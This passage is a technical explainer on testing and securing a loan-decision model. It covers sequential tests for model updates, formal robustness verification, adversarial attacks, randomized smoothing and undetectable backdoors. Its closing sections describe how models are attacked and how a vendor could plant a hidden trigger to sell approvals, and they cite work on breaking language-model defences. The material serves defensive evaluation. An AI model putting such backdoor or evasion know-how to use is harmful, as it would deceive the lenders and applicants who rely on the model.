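Often the lender already has a model in use and wants to know whether an update is worse. This comparison can require far fewer repayment records than measuring either model's accuracy. If the two versions make the same decision about an applicant, whether the applicant repays cannot affect the difference in accuracy, so the lender needs repayment records only for applicants on whom the versions disagree. If they disagree on less than 1% of applications, the lender can conclude without any repayment records that the update is at most one percentage point less accurate.

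*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this into a test called DISCERN that stays valid whenever the tester stops. It first estimates the rate of disagreement from unlabelled cases, then, if necessary, uses labels for a sample of the disagreements. In replays of 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Where the test needed labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random. The method works for loan decisions but not for open-ended chatbot replies graded by a judge, because it needs outputs that are either the same or different and a score that depends only on the output and the right answer.

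In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) have a second model judge every answer from a language model and pay people to check some of the judgements. A betting test then decides whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. The usual formula for reducing variance sends people mainly the answers about which the judge is unsure. The test therefore seldom checks an answer that the judge is 99% sure about, and has to give that check a very large weight when it happens. One unexpected result could then wipe out the test's betting capital, so every bet has to be small and the evidence builds slowly. In the simulations, the usual formula needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their design checks an answer more often the further its score could fall below the judge's prediction,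 and it needed the fewest labels of the methods they compared.

### Batteries of tests

The lender will probably run several tests, perhaps one for each of twelve regions. If the model must pass all of them, the risk of a false pass does not grow with the number of tests. An unacceptable model breaks the specification in at least one region, and to be released it must pass that region's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The lender can therefore keep the 5% limit for each test instead of dividing it by twelve.

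Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a test with 32 slices, or subgroups of the test data, in which the model was slightly beyond the tolerance on one slice. A rule requiring evidence of acceptability on every slice released the model in 2.6% of trials. The reverse rule, which blocks a model only when some slice shows significant harm, released it in 99.7% of trials with the usual correction for running many tests, compared with 92.7% when there was only one slice. The correction requires stronger evidence of harm as slices are added, so dividing the data more finely makes this rule more lenient.

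Requiring a model to pass several tests makes it more likely that a good model will be rejected. If twelve independent tests each pass a good model 95% of the time, it passes all twelve only $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, of the time. Tests that share cases are usually not independent, and then the figure can be anywhere between 40% and 95%. For a good model to pass twelve independent tests 95% of the time, it has to pass each one 99.6% of the time. If each test has to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%, it then needs about 2,400 cases instead of about 1,550. A team that keeps adding tests without adding cases will reject more good models, and may end up ignoring the results.

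The risk of a false pass grows when a single success is enough, as when a team tests several candidate models and releases any that passes. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance. With a nominal risk of 5% for each, the team released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A team can instead fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each at the full 5% and stop at the first failure.

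### Reusing a test set

Testing every release on the same cases is similar to testing many candidates, but each result can also influence the next model. This can happen even if the developer never sees the cases and learns only whether each model passed. The formulas above assume that nobody used the test cases to choose the model, so their guarantees no longer hold.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that budgets for this. Continuous integration is the practice of running a set of tests automatically whenever a developer submits a change. In ease.ml/ci, the team writes a condition using three quantities: $n$, the accuracy of the new model, $o$, the accuracy of the old one, and $d$, the share of cases on which their predictions differ. "New model better by two points" becomes

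$$n-o>0.02\ \pm\ 0.01,$$

where 0.01 is the permitted error in the estimate. The team also states a reliability, such as 99.99%, and how many times it expects to use the test set. The system replies with the number of labelled cases it needs.

The condition is true if the whole interval around the measured gain lies above two points, false if the whole interval lies below, and unknown otherwise. The team decides beforehand whether an unknown result counts as a pass or a fail. A team that wants to avoid false passes counts it as a fail, so with a margin of one point, the measured gain has to exceed three points.

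To compute the sample size, ease.ml/ci applies Hoeffding's bound to each accuracy separately, allotting half of the permitted error and half of the permitted risk to each. It then corrects for reuse of the test data. If the developer never sees the results, 32 models give 32 chances of a mistake, so the system divides the risk by 32. If the developer sees each pass or fail, there are $2^{32}$ (about four billion) possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different next model. The system therefore divides the risk by $2^{32}$, which makes a mistake unlikely whichever sequence occurs. The sample size remains practical only because it depends on the logarithm of the risk.

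The table gives the number of cases needed for the two-point condition at 99.99% reliability. The last column uses a sharper inequality, which applies when the versions disagree on at most 10% of cases.

| Use of the test set | Hoeffding's bound | At most 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 198,000 | 22,000 |
| 32 comparisons, results hidden from the developer | 267,000 | 29,000 |
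| 32 comparisons, each result shown | 642,000 | 67,000 |

A team can show the developer results and still need only the smaller number of cases if it replaces the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, the developer has seen only failures, so just 32 histories are possible.

As in Balachandran's later method, people need to label only the cases where the models disagree. Renggli and colleagues calculate that this takes 2,188 labels per new model, but their formula covers a single comparison. If the guarantee has to hold over all 32 comparisons with results shown, the first model needs about 6,700 labels (a tenth of 67,000), though later models can reuse some of them.

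Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. That estimate fits simple images or short texts, but the lender has to wait months or years to find out who repays, and more engineers would not shorten the wait. It would do better to hide results from its developers, accept a wider margin or keep part of its records untouched for the final decision.

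### What more cases cannot fix

A larger sample reduces only the effect of chance. Suppose the students missing from the lender's old files will make up a tenth of future applicants. If 4% of ordinary applications and 20% of student applications have a decision-changing edit, the true failure rate will be 5.6%. A test on a million old applications would put the rate very close to 4% and pass the model with great confidence. Renggli and colleagues list the inability to detect such a shift as a limitation of ease.ml/ci. The lender can protect itself only by sampling from current applicants and separately checking any group it has reason to think is different.

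A low failure rate among ordinary applicants does little to protect a lender from an adversary, who can choose the input. Suppose one application in 100,000 contains a combination of fields that makes the model approve a person with no income. The model would pass the test with 2,995 cases 97% of the time, and that result would be correct, because its failure rate is far below 1 in 1,000. But a fraudster who discovers the combination can use it in every application, and the model will fail every time. To guard against this, the lender has to prove that no such combination exists within a stated set of inputs, or search for one as a fraudster would.

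## Proving that small input changes cannot alter a decision

To prove that no small change to an application alters the decision, a verifier computes bounds on the network's output over all the changed applications.

### The robustness specification

Let $x$ be an application, and let $f_i(x)$ be the score that a network gives to class $i$, such as "approve" or "refuse". The network chooses the class with the highest score. Call that class $c$. The network is adversarially robust at $x$, with perturbation radius ε, if

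$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ f_c(x')>f_i(x')\ \text{ for every } i\neq c.$$

Under this condition, the original class still scores higher than any other for every input within ε of the original. The difference $f_c-f_i$ is the margin, and a verifier has to show that the lowest margin over the whole set is above zero. The lender's model gives a single score, so its margin is the score minus 0.7 for an approved applicant and 0.7 minus the score for a refused one.

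The bars in the formula stand for a distance, which can be measured in more than one way. Under the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, every field may change by up to ε at once, so the allowed inputs form a box. Under the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, they form a ball, and a large change to one field leaves less room to change the others. With either norm, the lender has to rescale its fields first, because otherwise an ε that allows a one-dollar change in income would also allow a one-year change in employment. How large ε should be depends on what attackers can do, which a later section discusses.

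### Why exact verification is hard

Most verification research concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly find its lowest margin. But there are too many combinations to check one by one. Even the ACAS Xu networks, with only 300 units each, allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

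There are possible methods other than checking them all, but none is likely to be fast on every network, because Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\text{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ returns 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. An output $y_1$ that starts at 1 and subtracts one such unit per clause therefore equals 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs can also lie between 0 and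 1, so a second output $y_2$ adds up $x-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ over all the variables. This sum is zero when every variable is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. An input with $y_1\ge 1$ and $y_2\le 0$ then exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does.

Worst-case hardness is a poor predictor of how hard a particular network is to verify. In the 2026 verification competition, four tools solved all 100 problems in this benchmark, including some with 100 variables.

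### Interval bounds

Verifiers avoid most of the computation by finding a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact minimum. If the bound is above zero, the decision is robust; otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be too loose.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest value each unit could take, layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. It then applies the ReLU to both ends of the resulting range.

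A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, two hidden units and one margin:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad m=h_1+h_2-1.$$

Suppose the network approves an applicant when $m$ is positive. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so $m=1$ and the network approves. Now let each input change by up to 0.4. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, $x_2$ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between 0.2 and 1.8. Each hidden unit is therefore at least 0.2, and the margin is at least $0.2+0.2-1=-0.6$. Because this lower bound is negative, it does not prove that the network approves every input in this range.

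The bound is loose because it combines values that cannot occur together. $h_1$ reaches 0.2 only when $x_2=-0.4$, and $h_2$ reaches 0.2 only when $x_2=0.4$. In a deep network, this kind of error can grow with every layer.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds, of which CROWN is the best-known version, keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a unit's input $z$ is always positive over the allowed set, the ReLU changes nothing and the program replaces it with $z$. If $z$ is never positive, the program replaces the unit with 0. If $z$ can range from a negative value $l$ to a positive value $u$, the program encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

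$$\alpha z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The program then works backwards from the margin to the inputs, using the lower line for units that raise the margin and the upper line for units that lower it. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true margin. Over a box, its minimum is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α to raise this minimum.

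In the example, both units are always on when ε = 0.4, so the $x_2$ terms cancel and $m=(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)-1=2x_1-1$. The lowest margin is $2\times 0.6-1=+0.2$, so the approval is robust.

With ε = 0.6, the decision can change. The allowed set now includes the input (0.4, 0), where both hidden units equal 0.4 and the margin is −0.2. A verifier could find this counterexample by searching the set for low margins. Most tools run such a search before they attempt a proof, because a single counterexample makes a proof impossible. In this example, the largest change that the decision can withstand is just under 0.5.

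### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can also fail to prove that a robust decision is robust. At the input (0, 0), the same network has $m=-1$ and refuses the applicant. The refusal is robust if $1-h_1-h_2$ stays positive. With ε = 0.4, the input to each ReLU ranges from −0.8 to 0.8, so each unit could be on or off. The upper lines give $h_1\le 0.5(x_1+x_2)+0.4$ and $h_2\le 0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.4$. Adding them gives $h_1+h_2\le x_1+0.8\le 1.2$, so the lower bound on $1-h_1-h_2$ is −0.2.

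Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases:

1. Suppose $h_1$ is off. Then $h_1=0$ and $h_2$ is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. This case is finished.
2. Suppose $h_1$ is on. The lower bound is still −0.2, so the verifier splits again.
3. With $h_1$ on and $h_2$ off, the sum is at most 0.8, and the margin is at least 0.2.
4. With both on, the sum is $2x_1$, which is at most 0.8, and the margin is again at least 0.2.

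Every case now has a positive bound, so the refusal is robust. The table gives the lowest margin that each method can guarantee for the original decision.

| Input and radius | Intervals | Linear bounds | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), ε = 0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| (1, 0), ε = 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| (0, 0), ε = 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

A verifier that keeps splitting eventually reaches cases in which every unit is fixed. The network is linear in each case, so the verifier can solve each one exactly, which makes the method complete in principle. In practice, twenty undecided units can produce a million cases, and the verifier may run out of time. The fastest tools process many cases at once on graphics processors and choose carefully which unit to split next. For networks with few inputs, a tool can split the input ranges instead.

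### What the tools can solve

The annual competition VNN-COMP provides the clearest evidence of how well this works. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on seven ranked tools and 25 benchmark sets. The scoring of right and wrong answers was the same as in 2026. The tools ranked, from first to last, were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. In the main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 specifications and found counterexamples to another 1,082, with no wrong answers.

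The organisers presented the next results in July 2026. Thirteen tools competed on 30 benchmark sets, and α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks. "Unsolved" mostly means the tool ran out of time.

| Benchmark | Network parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collisions) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
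| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ViT (images, small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Every problem on the largest network in the table was solved, but more than a third of those on the tiny transformers were not. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some specifications for the largest network let only a single pixel change, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the problems that a basic version of CROWN could easily prove. A later section covers proofs for transformers that process language.

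The lender should find the safeNLP results encouraging. Those networks have 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, about the size of a modest credit model, and two tools solved all 1,080 problems with a limit of 20 seconds per problem. But well over half of the specifications were false, even though the developers had trained the networks to resist attacks.

A lender may not need the most advanced tool to start. One 2026 entry, SuperSimple, searched for a counterexample, tried linear bounds and then stopped without splitting. It solved 46% of the main track without a graphics processor, including 149 of 150 problems on networks that detect malicious software. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. A simple search can expose most fragile decisions, and more advanced methods are useful mainly for proving that the others are robust.

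Developers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its bounds are tight, but this can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested image classifiers trained in this way, allowing up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier proved it both correct and robust on 66.0%. With a limit of 8/255, a network of the same design was correct on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%.

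Unfinished proofs can also distort comparisons between networks. At the 2/255 limit, the verifier proved a wider network robust on 60.3% of images and the narrower one on 66.0%. It timed out on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one, so either network could be more robust.

### Who checks the verifier

A competition win is good evidence that a tool is reliable, but not proof. If a tool wrongly declares a specification true, the judges usually find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. The judges also marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong or unsupported, so its transformer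 results need independent confirmation.

The competition's organisers know the answers to some benchmarks in advance, which helps them check the tools' results. In the longer term, the competition also aims to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. Such checks will become more important as AI systems write more of the verifiers. The coding agent Claude Code built most of Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, over two months. None of Vibecheck's answers in the main track turned out to be wrong, but its users currently have to rely on that record.

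### The verified network and the deployed one

Even a correct proof usually applies to an ideal network with exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so its output can depend on the precision and the order of operations. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, $1000+4-1000$ gives 0, but $1000-1000+4$ gives 4. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add those parts can depend on the hardware, the software library or how many applications the lender scores at once.

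A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so that they always enclose the exact real-number answer. They also enclose the deployed network's answer if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of addition. But Szász and colleagues proved that if the deployed system may add in any order, some sums can produce a result outside the verifier's bounds. The proof covers interval bounds and more advanced methods, including CROWN. Sorting the numbers by size before adding them does not help, and the researchers suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard.

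The problem arose unintentionally in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples broke a specification on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. With the tolerance, the number of answers judged wrong rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not give proofs. The winner had no wrong answers under either rule. In 2026, the organisers gave full points for a counterexample whose output missed the condition by at most 0.0001, but did not let it overrule another tool's proof.

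### Certificates that allow for rounding

One response is to use a method simple enough that someone can verify the verifier itself. Lipschitz certification starts with a constant $L$ that limits how fast the margin can change anywhere, so moving the input by a distance $\varepsilon$ changes the margin by at most $L\varepsilon$. A decision is robust if its margin is greater than $L\varepsilon$. In the two-input example, $L$ is 2 under the Euclidean norm and the margin at (1, 0) is 1, so the method certifies every radius below 0.5, which is the exact limit in this case. In larger networks, $L$ is usually larger than necessary because the program computes it by multiplying the limits for the separate layers. Developers also have to train the network to keep $L$ small.

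*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a program for proving that small input changes cannot alter a neural network's decision. The program is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which checked both the certifier's code and the theory behind it. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding.

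The errors that Tobler and colleagues found in an earlier, unverified certifier show why this is worth the effort. For one model with very small weights, the certifier computed a constant that was far too low. It reported that the model was both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, but the team found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. It also certified any output in which all the classes had equal scores, although the slightest change could break such a tie.

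The Dafny certifier still assumes that the network computes without rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested how much this matters on three image classifiers. Its search found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, far below the 0.14 to 0.3 that people use for these models. When Murray changed the weights to magnify rounding errors, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at the usual radii. Rounding is therefore probably a minor concern for a lender that trains its own model.

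Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. In outline, the condition becomes

$$m(x)>L\varepsilon+D,$$

where $D$ limits the total effect of rounding on the margin over all the allowed inputs. Increasing $L$ would not be enough, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and on four of the five kinds of data that Murray tried, the stricter condition cost little. The exception was CIFAR-10, where measuring the model's actual rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss.

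The guarantee holds only if the hardware follows the standard rounding rules and the network uses only functions that the computer evaluates without rounding. The second condition allows ReLU but excludes the sigmoid function, which many credit models use to turn their last sum into a probability. The lender could leave out the sigmoid and compare the sum with 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7.

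Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier's code but assumed that the network computes without rounding error. Murray accounted for the network's rounding and checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

### Inputs far from the test cases

A more basic limitation, discussed in the first section, is that a proof about one application does not cover the next. It also doesn't show that the decision it covers was right, since a model that refuses everybody is robust at every input and every radius.

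The lender can partly answer the objection by treating its proofs as a sample. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 9,600 of the 10,000 held-out applications, and the lender counts the other 400 as failures. Using the exact confidence limit from the previous section, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 4.3% of future decisions lack this protection, provided future applicants resemble past ones. Each proof covers every alteration within the radius, including those an attacker would choose.

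A second answer is for the lender to run a fast certifier on every application as it arrives. Murray certified a test set of 500,000 cases, so volume should not be an obstacle. The lender does not need to know whether somebody has altered the application. If the altered version gets a certificate for radius ε and the original was within ε of it, the original would have received the same decision. Applications without a certificate could go to a loan officer, but only if there are few of them.

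A fraudster can also invent an application that resembles no real one. To guard against this, the lender needs a specification for a whole region of inputs, such as "no applicant with zero income gets a loan, whatever the other fields contain". Bound propagation and branch and bound also work on such regions, but larger regions give looser bounds and need more splitting. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers every state of several control systems with two to six inputs each, and three tools solved all 12 of its problems. The lender's applications have a few dozen fields. If a verifier cuts each field's range in half, every additional field doubles the number of pieces, so the lender may have to accept a narrower region or no answer.

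## Testing security where no proof is available

A lender may be unable to prove that its model is robust because the verifier runs out of time or because the vendor that sold the model keeps the weights secret. The lender can still test the model by attacking it. A successful attack gives the lender a counterexample, but a failed one doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack was weak.

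### Searching for adversarial inputs

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, uses the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. The attack shifts every field slightly in the direction that lowers the margin, returns any field that has left its allowed range to the nearest limit, and repeats these steps up to about 100 times. An attacker who cannot see the weights can send the model many altered applications and keep the changes that help.

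Such a search can miss a counterexample even in a tiny network. The network in the previous section approves an applicant when

$$m=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-1$$

is positive, so it refuses the applicant at (0, 0). If each input may change by up to 0.6, raising $x_1$ to 0.6 gives $m=0.2$ and an approval. But at (0, 0) both units are exactly at the point where they switch on, and common software libraries set the gradient there to zero. A search that starts at (0, 0) has no direction to follow and never moves. A random starting point within the allowed range works three times out of four, and ten random starts all fail only about once in a million attempts.

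Many published defences likewise obfuscated the gradient, making it useless to the search, but left the adversarial inputs in place. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises earlier attacks on defences. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. A later study found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and another broke all thirteen defences it examined. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 language-model defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

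The successful attackers adapted their search to each defence. A fixed set of attacks is easier to automate and is enough to break many bad defences. The best-known set, AutoAttack, combines four methods, one of which does not need gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, uses it to measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Three published defences on its main list score below 0.3%.

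AutoAttack can also be too weak. One model on the leaderboard had 71.28% accuracy against AutoAttack but only 64.20% when testers added adversarial images made for the model it was based on. Another had the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but fell to second place after a tailored attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

A lender can automate some checks on the attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, screens for misleading gradients partly by comparing attacks that use the model's weights with attacks that do not. If the attacks without the weights do much better, the gradients are probably misleading. The lender can also enlarge the perturbation radius until the allowed range includes both approved and refused applications. If the attack still cannot change the decision, it is faulty.

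Adaptive attacks take more skill, but AI agents can do part of this work. In early 2025, the best agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 21% of a set of real defence implementations. Models have improved greatly since then, so current agents would probably break far more.

### What robust accuracy measures

Robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack could break more cases. A proof gives a lower bound. For one small network, RobustBench lists 32.64% under attack and 32.24% provable, which leaves little room for doubt. (The network is also right on only 44.73% of unaltered images.)

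The lender can combine attacks and verification in the same way. Its robustness specification allows at most 500 of the 10,000 held-out applications to have a decision-changing edit. If an attack finds such edits for 700 applications, the model fails. If it finds them for 300, the result is inconclusive. But if a verifier also proves that 9,600 applications are robust, the true number is between 300 and 400, and the model passes. Attacking more applications would not replace the verifier, because a larger sample shows only how often this attack succeeds.

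The best defended image classifiers still make many mistakes under attack. On CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, the leading RobustBench model is right on 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, when every colour value may change by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger images and a thousand classes, testers usually allow changes of up to 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest of four models is right on 79.7% of unaltered ImageNet images and 62.3% under attack. Wang, Li and colleagues had already reached 71.0% under attack in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) by training a billion-parameter model on more than a billion images.

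Nearly all of these models get their robustness from adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found an average drop of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the allowed change. These figures are for images, and a credit model with a few dozen fields could lose more or less accuracy. The lender should measure the drop in its own model before deciding whether the extra security is worth the wrongful refusals and bad loans.

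### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack within a radius, and it needs only the model's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee in its standard form. The method replaces the original model with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each. The noise in every field follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
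2. Run the original model on a small batch of copies, and take the most common class as the candidate.
3. Run it on a large new batch and count the votes for the candidate. From this count, compute a lower confidence limit $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate class. This is the exact binomial limit from the section on sample sizes.
4. If $p$ is at most one half, decline to certify. Otherwise, certify the candidate class within the radius

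$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The radius is a Euclidean distance.

The formula comes from asking how much damage an attacker could do by moving the input a distance $d$. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote cannot change arbitrarily fast. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible model has a flat boundary between its classes, at right angles to the attacker's move. For that model, the candidate's probability falls from $p$ to

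$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

This probability stays above one half, and the candidate keeps its majority, as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. No other model can do worse, so the guarantee holds for models of any size or complexity.

If σ = 0.5 and $p=0.99$, the certified radius is about 1.16, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. To establish $p=0.99$ with 99.9% confidence, the tester needs 688 noisy copies if they all get the same class. With 100,000 copies, about 99,100 must get the same class. More copies increase the radius only slowly. Even if all 100,000 match, the radius is about 1.9.

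The certificate applies to the vote, also called the smoothed model, so the lender has to use the vote for its real decisions. The original model may still change its decision after a tiny edit. With few copies, the vote may be too close to produce an answer. Cohen and colleagues could classify an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program gave no answer for 12% of images. An attacker may also be able to make the vote close enough that the program gives no answer.

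Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because the sample of noise was unlucky. At 99.9% confidence, the lender should allow for up to ten false certificates among 10,000 applications. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without random sampling, considers this risk unacceptable for critical security uses. That seems too strict, because when all the votes match, raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of copies needed, from 688 to 1,375.

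Computing time is a more serious objection. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. More recently, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 model runs per image, and the smoothed model was both correct and certified at radius 0.14 on 56% of ImageNet images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying nearly ten times faster than the standard method by replacing much of the sampling with an analytical approximation.

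Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a certificate that takes one extra model run once the vote has chosen the class. Its guarantee is weaker because it allows, on average, up to a chosen share of future inputs, such as 5%, to be certified even though an attacker has changed the decision. These errors could all fall on one group of applicants. The guarantee also depends on the unaltered applications resembling those used to set up the test, and a fraudster can start from an unusual one.

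The certified radii are small compared with the changes that attack-based tests allow. Changing every colour value of a standard ImageNet image by 4/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 6, far beyond the certified radius of 0.14. The 56% certified accuracy and the 71% accuracy under attack are therefore not directly comparable. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 49% at radius 0.5 to 12% at radius 3.

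The lender has an easier task. Its model is small, so thousands of runs take little computing time, and its specification concerns only a 2% change in income, which is \$1,000 for an applicant who earns \$50,000. If the noise added to the income field has a standard deviation of \$1,500 and the lower limit on the vote is 75%, the certificate covers changes of up to \$1,012. If the specification covered yes-or-no fields such as home ownership, the lender would need another kind of noise, with its own formula, because adding 0.4 to such a field makes no sense.

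### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way to change a model's decisions using a trigger that only the attacker knows how to produce. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan model. The company keeps a secret method for slightly altering any application so that the model approves it, and could then sell approvals. Testing the model on held-out applications would not expose the backdoor, because ordinary applicants almost never produce a trigger by accident.

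Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors. More exactly, no program whose running time grows reasonably with the size of the model can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They proved this for two situations:

- **The tester can only query the model.** Any model can have an undetectable backdoor, and the tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as online banking does.
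- **The tester also has the weights and the training data.** The proof covers particular training methods, including one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain problems about lattices and graphs are hard to solve. Whether the same is true of other common training methods is an open question.

The theorem rules out a scanner that can certify any model as free of backdoors. Scanners can still find cruder backdoors, so they are worth running, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if its vendor has the skill and motive to hide one.

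The result also limits robustness proofs. Suppose every input to a backdoored model has a nearby input that changes the decision. A sound verifier then cannot certify any of this model's decisions. If it often certified the honest model's decisions, anyone could use it to tell the two models apart, which the theorem rules out. An efficient verifier must therefore return "unknown" for nearly every input to both models. A completed proof is still valid, whoever trained the model. If the lender has proved 9,600 decisions robust, no trigger within the perturbation radius can change them. Smoothing certificates give the same protection, up to their small chance of error, because they assume nothing about the original model. Neither method protects against a trigger that requires a larger change.

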